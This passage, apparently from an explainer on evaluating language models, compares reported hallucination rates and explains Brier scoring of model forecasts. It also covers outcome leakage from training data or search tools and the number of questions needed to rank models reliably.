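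Other tests use the name "hallucination rate" for different figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day 2%. Those were OpenAI's own figures, and they are not comparable with the 59% for Astra's successor on AA-Omniscience.

### Forecasts of real events

When a language model forecasts an event, such as a central bank cutting interest rates by June, it gives the probability of the event instead of the probability that its answer is right. The Brier score then works as it did for the rain forecasts in the first section. A forecast of 20% is equivalent to 80% confidence in "no", and both get the same score.

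A fair ranking requires the models to answer the same questions at about the same time, because questions become easier as the date of the event approaches. Testing models on past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but the outcomes must not be in the training data or available through a search tool. A model with access to the outcome can state 99% and get a Brier score of 0.0001 without any forecasting skill.

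Detecting a small difference in Brier score also takes many questions. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, and one model forecasts 80% while another forecasts 70%. The first model's expected score is better by 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. It takes about 256 independent questions for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Real questions often depend on the same election or war, so a reliable ranking would usually need more.
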